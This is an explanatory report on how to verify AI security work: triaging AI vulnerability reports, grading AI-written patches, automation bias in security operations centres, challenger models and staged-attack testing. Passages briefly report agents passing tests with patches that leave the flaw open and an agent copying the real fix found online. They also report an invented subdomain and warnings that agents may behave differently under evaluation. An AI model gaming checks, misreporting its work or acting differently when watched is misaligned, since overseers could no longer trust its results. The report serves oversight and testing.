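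The reviewer also looks for duplicates, since two people can send different images that trigger the same fault. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest part to automate. Even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones well, especially if they use the affected lines of code.

Severity is harder to judge. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance. Its engineers got better results from projects that document which attacks they defend against and how they rank flaws. The security documentation of PyCA, which maintains cryptographic software for Python, greatly reduced false positives, although the engineers give no figures.

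### What reproduction cannot settle

Reproducing a reported flaw shows what a program does, but someone still has to decide whether the program should do that. One respondent to the Pentest-Tools survey described a discount coupon that should work only once per customer. A tester can show that the coupon works twice, but only the shop knows whether it meant to allow this. SRLabs considers business logic the highest-risk gap in AI review, partly because AI-written code often comes without a person's explanation of what it is for.

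A demonstration may also depend on conditions that are hard for an attacker to meet, such as having an account, finding an unusual setting switched on, or getting the victim to click something. The reviewer should list these conditions because they affect severity. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) gives the official severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, of two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server. The flaw in Exim, a mail server, needs no login and scores 9.8, while the one in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, needs a login and scores 8.8. This difference would matter little to a company that never changed its default password.

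A vulnerability's impact may be greater or smaller than it first appears. A proof of concept that only crashes the photo library does not show whether a more skilled attacker could use the same memory error to take over the server. But attackers ignore most known vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes. Only Your Engineers Can Tell Which Ones Are* cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used about 1 per cent of the CVEs from 2025.

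### The load on maintainers

This checking takes time, while AI has made unconfirmed reports very easy to produce. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how three large projects were coping in May 2026.

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He asked reporters to read the documentation and write a patch as well. Requiring reporters to demonstrate the bug would not solve this problem, because every duplicate report could include a working demonstration.

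GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires reporters to validate AI-assisted findings themselves and include a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security. It closes reports in categories it has already listed as ineligible, which may lower the reporter's standing on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. These rules move much of the work of reproducing flaws from GitHub's staff to the reporter, but staff still have to rerun each proof of concept because it can also be wrong.

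The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, changed the incentives for reporters by no longer paying for reports. They also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and email. A month later, in February 2026, they returned to HackerOne because GitHub and email had worked less well than expected, but they did not resume payments.

In April, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem. The number of reports had risen, and a higher share proved to be real vulnerabilities than in 2024. Stenberg dates the improvement to the change in the programme, but AI tools were also getting better at the time, so the end of the payments may not fully explain it. He expects the good reports to cause a different problem, because volunteers have to fix every flaw they confirm.

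The flood of reports also affects people who send careful ones. Shubham Shah, a security researcher who co-founded Assetnote, said some organisations were taking far longer to review legitimate findings. He no longer expects to send his best work to some programmes he has contributed to for a decade.

Security testers who use AI tools themselves describe a similar burden. In the Pentest-Tools survey, nine in ten respondents who had used AI to generate findings said the results needed significant manual validation. One respondent spent two days going through 300 findings and judged 250 to be junk. Pentest-Tools sells testing software, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The survey is evidence that testers know the problem well, but it does not reliably measure any tool's error rate.

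### Finds that held up

Software maintainers have confirmed other AI findings. According to Tech Trenches, a single model flagged 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150, which Mozilla's security advisory grouped into 41 CVEs. A listing in the developer's advisory is good evidence that the flaws are real. Totals from different companies are hard to compare, however, because one CVE can cover many bugs, as in this case.

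Patch the Planet, a project run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, had experts check AI findings before disclosing them. In its first week, in June 2026, engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects and triaged the findings before maintainers saw them. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the companies Calif and HackerOne also helped with triage.

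The engineers filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes. Maintainers had closed 19 of the issues with a fix and accepted 37 of the changes. Many of the changes added tests, automated scanning or new features, so 37 is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes.

The response from the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, is stronger evidence. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws, including one that could make the library send login details to the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, which strongly suggests that they believed the reports. However, Trail of Bits does not say how many candidates its engineers rejected, so the results show what models and experts can do together but not the models' own false-positive rate.

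The search method also affects how much checking remains. On one heavily reviewed C library, GPT-5.5-Cyber chose to set up a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It finished in under a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. A reviewer can immediately rerun the input that caused a crash, but may have only the model's argument for a flaw it inferred from reading code.

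According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic reported a much larger total of 23,019 possible flaws, which its Mythos model flagged in over 1,000 open-source projects. Only a small share of these, all rated high-severity, were assessed further, and more than 90% of those were found to be real. Tech Trenches does not say how many were assessed or by whom.

That rate cannot be applied to all 23,019 findings. Less severe findings may be confirmed less often, and if the assessors started with the clearest cases, even the remaining high-severity ones could have a lower rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that Anthropic had not released the details and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch by early June. Both have ordinary explanations. Details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and Anthropic sends each project only as many findings as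 its maintainers can handle. Still, outsiders can treat the total only as a count of candidate vulnerabilities.

### Confirming a patch

AI agents increasingly write fixes as well as reports, and fixes are harder to confirm. Testers can confirm a flaw by finding one input that triggers it, but they can't prove that a patch removed the flaw just by trying inputs that fail, because an untested input might still trigger it. They must also check that the rest of the program still works.

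Le and colleagues show how a patch can fail the second requirement. PHP's range() function returns a list of values between two limits, and a bug made it crash when one limit was an array, as in range(9.9, []). The function treated limits of mixed types as if both were text, and the maintainers corrected the condition that caused this. A more defensive patch would leave the condition alone and raise an error just before the crash if either limit is not text.

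Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text '0' to a number. The maintainers added a test for this case along with their fix, and only that test distinguishes the two patches.

A patch can also stop one crash and leave the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The virtual machine, which runs the compiled code, expected an array and read the wrong memory. The maintainers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent added a check to the virtual machine at the point of the crash. The supplied input no longer caused the crash, but a similar array operation still triggered the same memory error.

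Shen and colleagues looked at 92 tasks in an older benchmark where the maintainers' fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64 per cent of them, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed one of the listed functions and still passed the test with the supplied input.

### The dispute over 26 and 86 per cent

Two very different success rates for AI patches circulated in 2026, both based on the same experiments. The password manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 generate 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The researchers chose flaws whose real fixes had to change several parts of the code. These included the Exim and ActiveMQ flaws and Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look up the real fix.

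1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0 per cent of the remaining patches fixed the flaw with no harmful side effects. Another 20.1 per cent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9 per cent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the findings of a critique that Trail of Bits published in September. Of 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86 per cent) blocked the exploit that 1Password had supplied. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits considers this figure far too generous as a measure of success, because blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

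The two rates measure different things. A patch that blocks the supplied exploit but rejects valid input, like the defensive PHP patch, counts as a success in the 86 per cent rate and a failure in the 26 per cent rate. The rates also cover different sets of patches, since 3,067 is about half the number that 1Password graded.

Other studies find a similar drop when they apply stricter tests to the same patches. Le and colleagues ran the tests that maintainers had written for each fix. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Le and colleagues' results for the newest model they tested. Shen and colleagues first tried more inputs that crashed the original program, then also checked that the patched program still handled harmless inputs correctly.

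| Patches | Stop the supplied exploit or crash | Pass a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Top three agents (Shen and colleagues) | Over 97% | 75–82% with more crashing inputs; about half when normal behaviour must also survive |
| Newest Claude model tested (Le and colleagues) | About 90% | About 61% pass the maintainers' tests |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 (1Password) | 86%, as counted by Trail of Bits | 26%, as graded by 1Password |

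1Password's drop is the largest, and the choice of test may not explain all of it. Trail of Bits found that some of the prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning effort. 1Password replies that it was modelling constraints developers plausibly face, including mistaken diagnoses. Both points are reasonable. The 26 per cent is an average over prompts of mixed quality, so it is weak evidence of what these models can do with good instructions and freedom to test.

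The effect of good instructions is unclear. 1Password's page, as revised in October, gives a success rate of 31 per cent with correct guidance and 15 per cent with incorrect guidance. In August, TechRadar's *Shock horror* reported 65 per cent with proper guidance. The difference may come from a change in which prompts count as correct guidance, but the revised page does not explain it. Until 1Password reconciles the figures, only the finding that wrong guidance does harm is well supported.

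The grading also has problems. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and 1Password averaged the results. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the original paper, reports that the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9 per cent of the time.

The graders also treated the maintainers' fix as the right answer. For Copy Fail, that fix introduced a new bug, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 repeated the bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. For the Chrome flaw, about two-fifths of the patches with the right overall design moved the vulnerability elsewhere, and the graders still marked many of them as clean.

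flyingpenguin presents these errors as evidence of deliberate deception. They certainly make the 26 per cent unreliable, but the errors on these two flaws made the models look better than they were. Correcting them would lower the success rate, while better prompts might have raised it, so the true rate could lie on either side of 26 per cent.

flyingpenguin also notes that the study has no human baseline. The kernel maintainers' first fix was faulty, and so was a fix by the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, who had written their own in place of one from Trail of Bits. Two cases cannot establish how often people get complex patches right, but they are a reason not to assume that the maintainers' version is correct. Shen and colleagues checked every reference patch by hand and discarded those that did not remove the underlying flaw.

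Both sides have interests in the outcome. 1Password used the paper to launch a research team. The paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee who also criticises the paper, says its authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits.

*PatchBench* gives a better estimate because it runs the patched programs instead of relying on models' opinions of them. Wheeler reports that the best of the 11 agents solved 59 per cent of the 213 tasks, and that 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. The benchmark deliberately uses C and C++ flaws that must be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes, so agents should do better on simpler flaws. Wheeler expects AI to be especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines.

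The models are also improving. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compares results on the same 63 vulnerabilities. Claude Code with a 2025 model patched 33 of them correctly, and the best setups in early 2026 patched about 45.

A team can measure this itself by giving an agent vulnerabilities the team has already fixed, but it has to keep the fixes out of the agent's reach. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, an agent with web access fetched the real fix within its first four tool calls. Another found an earlier, related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. Models may also have memorized fixes during training. On the older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches were extremely similar to the maintainers' patches. The test is fairer if the vulnerabilities are recent and the agent can't access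 the web or the project's later history.

To check a new patch, a reviewer can run the supplied exploit, try variations on it, and look for other routes to the same faulty code. The project's existing tests should still pass, and the reviewer should add tests of valid inputs close to the ones that caused the crash, such as range(9.9, '0'). Someone who knows the code then needs to read the change. Shen and colleagues cite a study of two patching systems in which 16 to 38 per cent of the patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

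In 1Password's experiments, both models often patched a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, by neutralising selected characters in users' input. This might block the known exploit, but it leaves in place the unsafe component that evaluates the input, and a different input might still reach it. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one. Generating and automatically testing a patch cost under $3 on average, excluding the cost of confirming that the patch was correct. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands the code well enough to judge a complex patch could often have written a correct one.

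## Do human reviewers and second models catch the errors?

Someone who reads an AI's verdict before looking at the evidence may agree with it by default. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, people with this bias overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. In a SOC, an analyst might close an alert about a real attack because the agent called it benign, or isolate a healthy laptop because the agent called it infected. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so results from aviation or medicine may not apply to security.

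### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

The evidence from security work is thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how signals such as confidence scores affect analysts' decisions. Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent is useful because he planted errors. In each analyst's queue of 25 emails, the agent wrongly labeled one phishing email harmless and one harmless email malicious. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

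| Email | Wrong, with the agent's verdict | Wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, agent wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |

About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict missed the phishing email, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. If the analysts who saw the verdict would have done as well as the control group without it, 83 per cent of them would have been right, and the verdict changed about a third of those correct judgements. This is an estimate from comparing two groups, since no analyst recorded an opinion before seeing the verdict.

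The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. Analysts with the agent came across the planted phishing email among the harmless ones at the back of the queue, while the control group could come across it anywhere. Bono's third group saw the agent's order without its verdicts, so its results could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but he reports results on the planted errors only for the other two groups.

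False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept them without scrutiny. However, each group had only about 50 people, so the true effect could be as large as 25 percentage points. The control group got nearly half of these harmless emails wrong without advice, so the emails were probably hard to judge.

The analysts had reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95 per cent of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues, and those who saw the verdicts raised far fewer false alarms about harmless email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations as a possible remedy for automation bias. These analysts had them and still missed nearly half of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless.

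The analysts caught 54 per cent of the phishing emails planted among those the agent had cleared, and nobody would have caught any if the agent had closed them without human review. This is a reason to doubt Bono's argument that there is little point in having people read cleared emails.

How an AI explains its recommendations may also affect how closely people check them. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, with four styles of explanation for the AI's recommendations.

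| Explanation | Correct judgements | Time per alert | Judgements changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence level, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

Written reasoning was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Asking what would change the recommendation took longer and led people to inspect it more. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns against generalising from 24 people. She also does not report how often the AI was wrong or how many judgements changed from right to wrong. Every participant used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the explanations made people better than they would have been without it.

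### What analysts do in practice

Analysts who ask a model for facts rather than a verdict have less chance to defer to it. In the 3,090 queries that Singh and colleagues studied at eSentire, 31 per cent were about understanding or writing commands, 22 per cent about writing or editing text, and 11 per cent about code and search patterns. Only about 4 per cent asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Three-quarters of the conversations with more than one query had only two or three. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred evidence and made the decisions themselves.

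The 4 per cent figure may understate the model's influence. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often also covered its inferred purpose and suspicious behaviour, which comes close to a verdict. GPT-4 had no access to the firm's internal systems, so analysts had good reason not to ask it to decide a case. They might ask different questions of an agent that has already searched the logs.

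Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the model's answers were correct or led to better decisions. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent errors. Analysts noticed some mistakes, but the query records cannot show how many they missed. Use was voluntary and very uneven, with one person sending about 600 of the queries.

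In the university field study, where the agent did offer verdicts, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Analysts filed the draft's text word for word on 35 tickets and deleted its stated uncertainty on 26. The published totals imply that they accepted all 38 benign draft verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but automation bias could also produce this result. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to find out.

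Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease concern about overtrust, because analysts changed verdicts and caught an invented subdomain. They note that the agent was not an official tool and that analysts used it at their own risk, which may have made them more careful. If managers approve a tool, analysts may check it less. Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

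Making evidence easier to inspect changed how the university analysts worked. They used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks, when it reported lookups as text. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, which the model could not have invented because it could only write text. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90 per cent of later tickets. A screenshot lets a reviewer confirm a result without repeating the lookup, but it cannot show that the agent looked up the right thing. For example, the agent could provide a genuine screenshot of the logs for FIN-12, which is the wrong laptop.

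### The order of review

An analyst can read the AI's verdict first, investigate before reading it, or review the evidence the AI collected while the verdict stays hidden. The table compares what is known about each approach.

| Order of review | Time per case | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Medians of 8 to 21 minutes for the three heaviest users of the university's agent | In Bono's trial, more missed phishing when the agent was wrong, but fewer false alarms when it was right |
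| Own view first | About 8 to 20 minutes by hand for an ordinary ticket, by the same analysts' estimates, plus time to read the AI's report | General research suggests less over-reliance, but people may ignore good advice |
| Evidence without the verdict | Not measured; probably less than a full manual investigation | Not measured in a SOC |

The times for the university's agent include its running time and any interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. The manual times are estimates the analysts gave in interviews before they had the agent, so comparing the two ranges is not a fair test of speed.

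The statement about forming a view before seeing the AI's output comes from research that Singh and colleagues cite. In that research, delaying the output reduced over-reliance on AI advice but risked under-reliance. A full manual investigation also takes up most of the time that the agent was supposed to save. To save time, the analyst could instead read the alert and a few raw records, write down a provisional verdict, and then open the report. If the two verdicts differ, the analyst knows where to look. This is a reasonable precaution, but these studies did not test it on SOC analysts.

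Singh and colleagues recommend showing evidence without a label for investigative tasks, because most analysts asked for this. The analyst then makes the decision, but the AI still chooses the evidence. Hiding a "benign" label will not help if the AI also left out the record that contradicts it, so the analyst needs to see which searches the AI ran and be able to run others.

### Adding a challenger

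A second model costs less than a second analyst and can review every case. It can serve as a challenger, assigned to dispute the first model's verdict. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, tested this on 60 alerts from a working SOC.

WARDEN starts each investigation with a score of about 50 out of 100, raising it when it finds evidence of an attack and lowering it when it finds a harmless explanation. It returns a verdict of true positive if the score is above 70 and false positive if it is below 30, and leaves anything in between to a person. The challenger reviews a case if the alert is very severe, the score is between 30 and 70, or the alert concerns a high-impact threat such as ransomware. It receives the alert, the investigation steps and the proposed verdict.

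Fixed rules closed nine of the 60 alerts without an investigation. The challenger reviewed 35 of the remaining 51 and changed four scores: from 30 to 45, 40 to 30, 32 to 45, and 92 to 82. None of these changes crossed a threshold, so no verdicts changed.

Investigations with a challenger took an average of 5 minutes 14 seconds, about two minutes longer than those without one. Some of the extra time is probably due to harder cases. In one published case, the challenger itself took 48 seconds.

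The challenger improved some reports by correcting labels for attack techniques and pointing out gaps in the evidence, which the investigating agent then filled. Zane suggests that the challenger also holds the investigating agent to a high standard, but he did not run the same alerts without the challenger, so the test cannot show this.

There may have been little for the challenger to correct. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 results as fully satisfactory, five as partly satisfactory and one as wrong. But they had seen WARDEN's verdicts before rating them and had chosen which alerts to submit. The thesis describes those alerts as ambiguous in one place and simple in another, so it is hard to tell how difficult the test was.

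Under the rules for calling the challenger, if the first agent wrongly gives a low-severity alert a score of 10, it closes the alert as a false positive without a second review. Analysts in Bono's trial were also too ready to accept confident benign verdicts. A SOC could send the challenger a random sample of alerts closed this way, with the first verdict hidden so that the challenger has to reach its own.

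### Votes and shared mistakes

Another approach is to run an investigation several times and take the majority verdict. In one of Qian's tests, the most frequent answers were right more often than the others, but still wrong half the time.

A vote removes only mistakes that differ between runs. Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 real attacks three times, and each run misses 100 of them. If the runs err independently, the chance that at least two miss the same attack is:

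3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority verdict then misses 28 attacks instead of 100. If all three runs miss the same 100 attacks, the vote misses all 100, and the team has paid for three investigations instead of one. The table's middle row shows a mixed case, where every run misses the same 50 attacks and each independently misses about 50 others.

| How the three runs err | Missed by the majority | Missed by all three |
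|---|---|---|
| Independently | 28 | 1 |
| Half of each run's mistakes are shared | 58 | 50 |
| Always together | 100 | 100 |

Unanimous agreement is therefore strong evidence only if the runs' errors are independent. If the runs always make the same errors, they agree on every case, including the 100 they get wrong.

Runs can share mistakes because they use the same data, prompt or training. On FIN-22, the record that would have exposed the intruder was in a log the SOC did not collect, so no number of runs could have found that record. If a prompt incorrectly describes a server as a test machine, every run may dismiss attacks on it. A model that learned in training to distrust certain file names will probably distrust them every time.

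Switching to a different model does not solve the problems with data and prompts, and may not solve the problem with training. Most of the models that Anand and colleagues tested raised the same false alarms about suspicious-looking names. The two models that graded 1Password's patches used the official Copy Fail fix as their reference answer, and they seldom caught the bug copied from it.

A checker is more likely to catch errors when it has separate evidence. In Zhang's experiment, models misled by falsified detectors regained most of their accuracy with a check that used raw traffic data. In a SOC, a checker could query the identity system instead of rereading the endpoint logs that the first agent used.

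A team can measure a checker by running it on cases with known answers, including some the first agent got wrong, and counting how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many right ones it overturns. A checker that disputes everything will catch every error, but people will have to settle every case. The agreement rate is less useful, because WARDEN's challenger would agree with every verdict whether it had verified them all or missed every error.

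### When the reviewer's answer becomes the score

Analysts' decisions can also be used to measure the AI's accuracy. Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from the AI agents in its own SOC rose from 60 to 92 per cent. It calculates this by comparing each AI verdict with the reason the analyst selected when closing the case.

The analysts could see the AI's verdict when they selected that reason. Suppose an agent is wrong on 20 of 100 alerts, and analysts would get all 100 right without seeing its verdicts. They would then agree with the agent on 80. If they saw the verdicts and accepted half of the wrong ones, they would agree with it on 90. The agent's measured accuracy would rise by ten points without any improvement in the agent, and the SOC would have closed ten alerts incorrectly.

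This may have inflated Elastic's gain as well as its final score. When the figure was 60 per cent, analysts had begun to ignore the AI's summaries because they did not trust them, so their decisions were more independent of the AI. Later, they began to read the summaries and close cases based on them. Elastic also added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case with one click, so agreeing with the AI takes less work than disagreeing.

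Some of the gain is probably real. Before deciding, the agents now receive local context that agents often lack: instructions written for each detection rule, details about the user, and the outcomes of cases from the past 30 days. But Elastic does not report separate results for attacks and harmless alerts, so a high overall score could hide a poor detection rate.

The past cases also create a feedback loop. Elastic prompts one of the agents to treat the analyst's closure reason and summary as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict, the case becomes evidence that similar alerts are harmless, so the agent is more likely to repeat the verdict and the next analyst sees a precedent for it. Analysts can mark a verdict as incorrect and explain why, which helps with the mistakes they notice.

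A SOC could get a fairer score by hiding the AI's verdict on a random sample of cases until the analyst has filed a closure reason. It could also mark which past closures came from this sample so that the agents give them more weight. Analysts would lose the AI's help on those cases. Analysts can also make mistakes on their own, so the team would still need staged attacks to measure the detection rate.

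### Do analysts lose the skill to check?

An analyst who rarely investigates by hand may eventually be unable to spot the AI's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias discourages the active reasoning that keeps people competent. Towards the end of the university field study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When the agent was offline for maintenance, this analyst and two others asked when it would be back.

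However, depending on a tool does not necessarily mean that someone has lost a skill. The same analyst said that the agent took over boring procedural work and left more time to examine tickets in depth. On 12 tickets, analysts found a device, a user or the contents of the traffic themselves after the agent's tools had returned nothing, so they could evidently still do that part of the work by hand.

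Analysts may also learn from models. At eSentire, analysts mostly asked what commands and scripts did, and some of the longer conversations were about subjects such as how authentication works. Singh and colleagues did not test whether analysts who read an explanation of a command recognised it the next time or just asked again.

Neither study measured how well analysts worked without AI before and after they started using it. The university analysts had the agent for only four months, and their managers gave access only to people with at least six months' experience in the SOC. The university study therefore provides little evidence about newcomers who learn the job with an agent and may never acquire the manual skills.

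*AI cybersecurity study*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a follow-up to the agency's eSentire research that will use two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience. The follow-up may show whether analysts ask for more verdicts and fewer explanations over time, but the query logs will not show how they perform without the model.

A SOC can test whether its analysts are losing skill by having them work some tickets without the agent at regular intervals, including staged attacks with known answers, and comparing their results over time. A control group that never uses the agent would help separate lost skill from changes in the alerts, though few SOCs could keep one for long. The tickets that analysts close while the agent is offline allow a rougher comparison without giving analysts extra work.

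## How much checking does a finding need before anyone acts on it?

A SOC cannot repeat every AI investigation by hand, so it has to decide which findings to check and how thoroughly. The decision depends on how likely a finding is to be wrong and how much harm acting on it would cause.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Suppose an agent investigates 10,000 alerts, 100 of which concern real attacks. It detects 97.1 per cent of attacks and rejects 73.4 per cent of harmless alerts, the rates AWS published for its own agent in *SIR-Bench*.

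| Agent's verdict | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (flagged) | 97 | 2,633 | 2,730 | 3.6% |
| Benign (closed) | 3 | 7,267 | 7,270 | 0.04% |

The agent catches nearly every attack, but more than 96 per cent of its flags are false alarms because harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. Its work is still useful because the alerts it flags, about a quarter of the total, include 97 of the attacks. An alert it closes is about 25 times less likely to be an attack than one picked at random from the whole queue.

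These shares change with the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 alerts were real, about 0.4 per cent of the flags would be real. If 1,000 were real, the share would be about 29 per cent. A team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its own base rate. It can get one from past incidents, although the count will leave out attacks nobody noticed.

### Rechecking closed alerts

The three attacks among the 7,270 closed alerts are the most dangerous errors, and random rechecks are a poor way to find them. Investigating 300 randomly chosen closures by hand would take analysts about 65 hours at 13 minutes each, the average for the eight tickets that Banstola and colleagues worked manually. The sample would contain 300 × 0.0004 = 0.12 missed attacks on average, so the analysts would find none nearly nine times in ten.

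A clean sample, one in which rechecks find no missed attacks, sets only a loose upper limit on the error rate. If a share m of closures are missed attacks, the chance that n random rechecks find none is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean rechecks, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of closures are missed attacks.

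One per cent of the closures is about 73 alerts, so an agent that missed 73 of the 100 attacks would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.04 per cent would take about 7,500 clean rechecks, more than there are closures. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the analysts recognise every missed attack in the sample.

Random rechecks are better at finding faulty methods than missed attacks, because faulty methods are much more common. If the agent based 5 per cent of its closures on a query that had failed, a random sample of 300 closures would contain about 15 of them.

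A team is more likely to find missed attacks if it rechecks more of the closed alerts in riskier categories. In *SIR-Bench*, AWS's agent missed about 6 of 100 attacks involving misconfigured systems but only about 1 of 135 involving password guessing. It also correctly closed 83 per cent of the harmless misconfiguration alerts, against 61 per cent for password guessing, which narrows the gap a little because the missed attacks are spread among more harmless closed alerts. If 1 per cent of the alerts in each category were real attacks, a closed misconfiguration alert would be about six times as likely to be an attack as a closed password-guessing alert, though still only about 1 in 1,400 would be. The counts are small, so the true ratio could be quite different.

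How much checking a finding needs depends on the damage an error could cause as well as the error rate. A team might recheck 10 per cent of closures on its most important servers and 1 per cent of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, it then has to count each one it finds on an important server as about 10 and each one elsewhere as about 100, because it sampled the two groups at different rates.

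### Staged attacks as a test

Staged attacks measure the detection rate much more efficiently because every case in the test is an attack. If an agent investigates 300 staged attacks and misses none, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, but this time the limit applies to the share of attacks missed. The clean sample of closures could not rule out 73 missed attacks in 100, while this test lowers that limit to one.

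An agent will usually miss some staged attacks. If it misses 3 of 100, its true miss rate on attacks of that kind could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. The result applies only to attacks like the staged ones, so the team should include the methods it fears most and those that leave faint traces in its logs.

The agent should not be able to recognise the test. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may behave differently under evaluation. The team can mix staged attacks into the ordinary queue and give the machines and accounts realistic names. Someone outside the investigation should hold the list of staged attacks, to score them and to stop a colleague from shutting down a real service in response to one.

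A detection rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested. The same six agencies recommend evaluating agents when models, tools or access change, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can revert to one that worked. For a SOC, that means rerunning the staged attacks before any such change goes live, including a new log source or a provider's update to a hosted model.

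Comparing the two versions case by case reveals more than comparing their totals. Suppose the new version misses ten staged attacks that the old one caught, and catches only one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. Running each version several times helps separate a real decline from ordinary variation. The team should also add new attacks occasionally, in case it has tuned the agent to the old ones.

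### When acting is worth its cost

Suppose a SOC can either contain the threat in a flagged alert or ignore it. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of a needless containment, and L the loss from a missed attack. The average costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

cost of ignoring = p × L

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

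As an invented example, let C be $2,000 and L be $50,000. The threshold is then 2,000 / 52,000, or 3.8 per cent, and the share of the agent's flags that are real attacks is just below it, at 3.6 per cent. Acting on a flag costs 0.964 × $2,000 = $1,928 on average, and ignoring it costs 0.036 × $50,000 = $1,800. A $50 manual check that settles the matter is far better than either, because the SOC then contains only the real attacks.

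The formula assumes that containment prevents the whole loss. It also leaves out the cost of containing a real attack, since the SOC would have to contain it anyway. If the intruder has a foothold on another machine and isolating this one prevents only half the loss, the threshold becomes 2,000 / (2,000 + 25,000), or 7.4 per cent.

The 3.6 per cent probability is an average over all flags. An analyst should use a much higher figure for an alert if the request contained database commands and the response was unusually large, and a lower one if there is a matching maintenance ticket.

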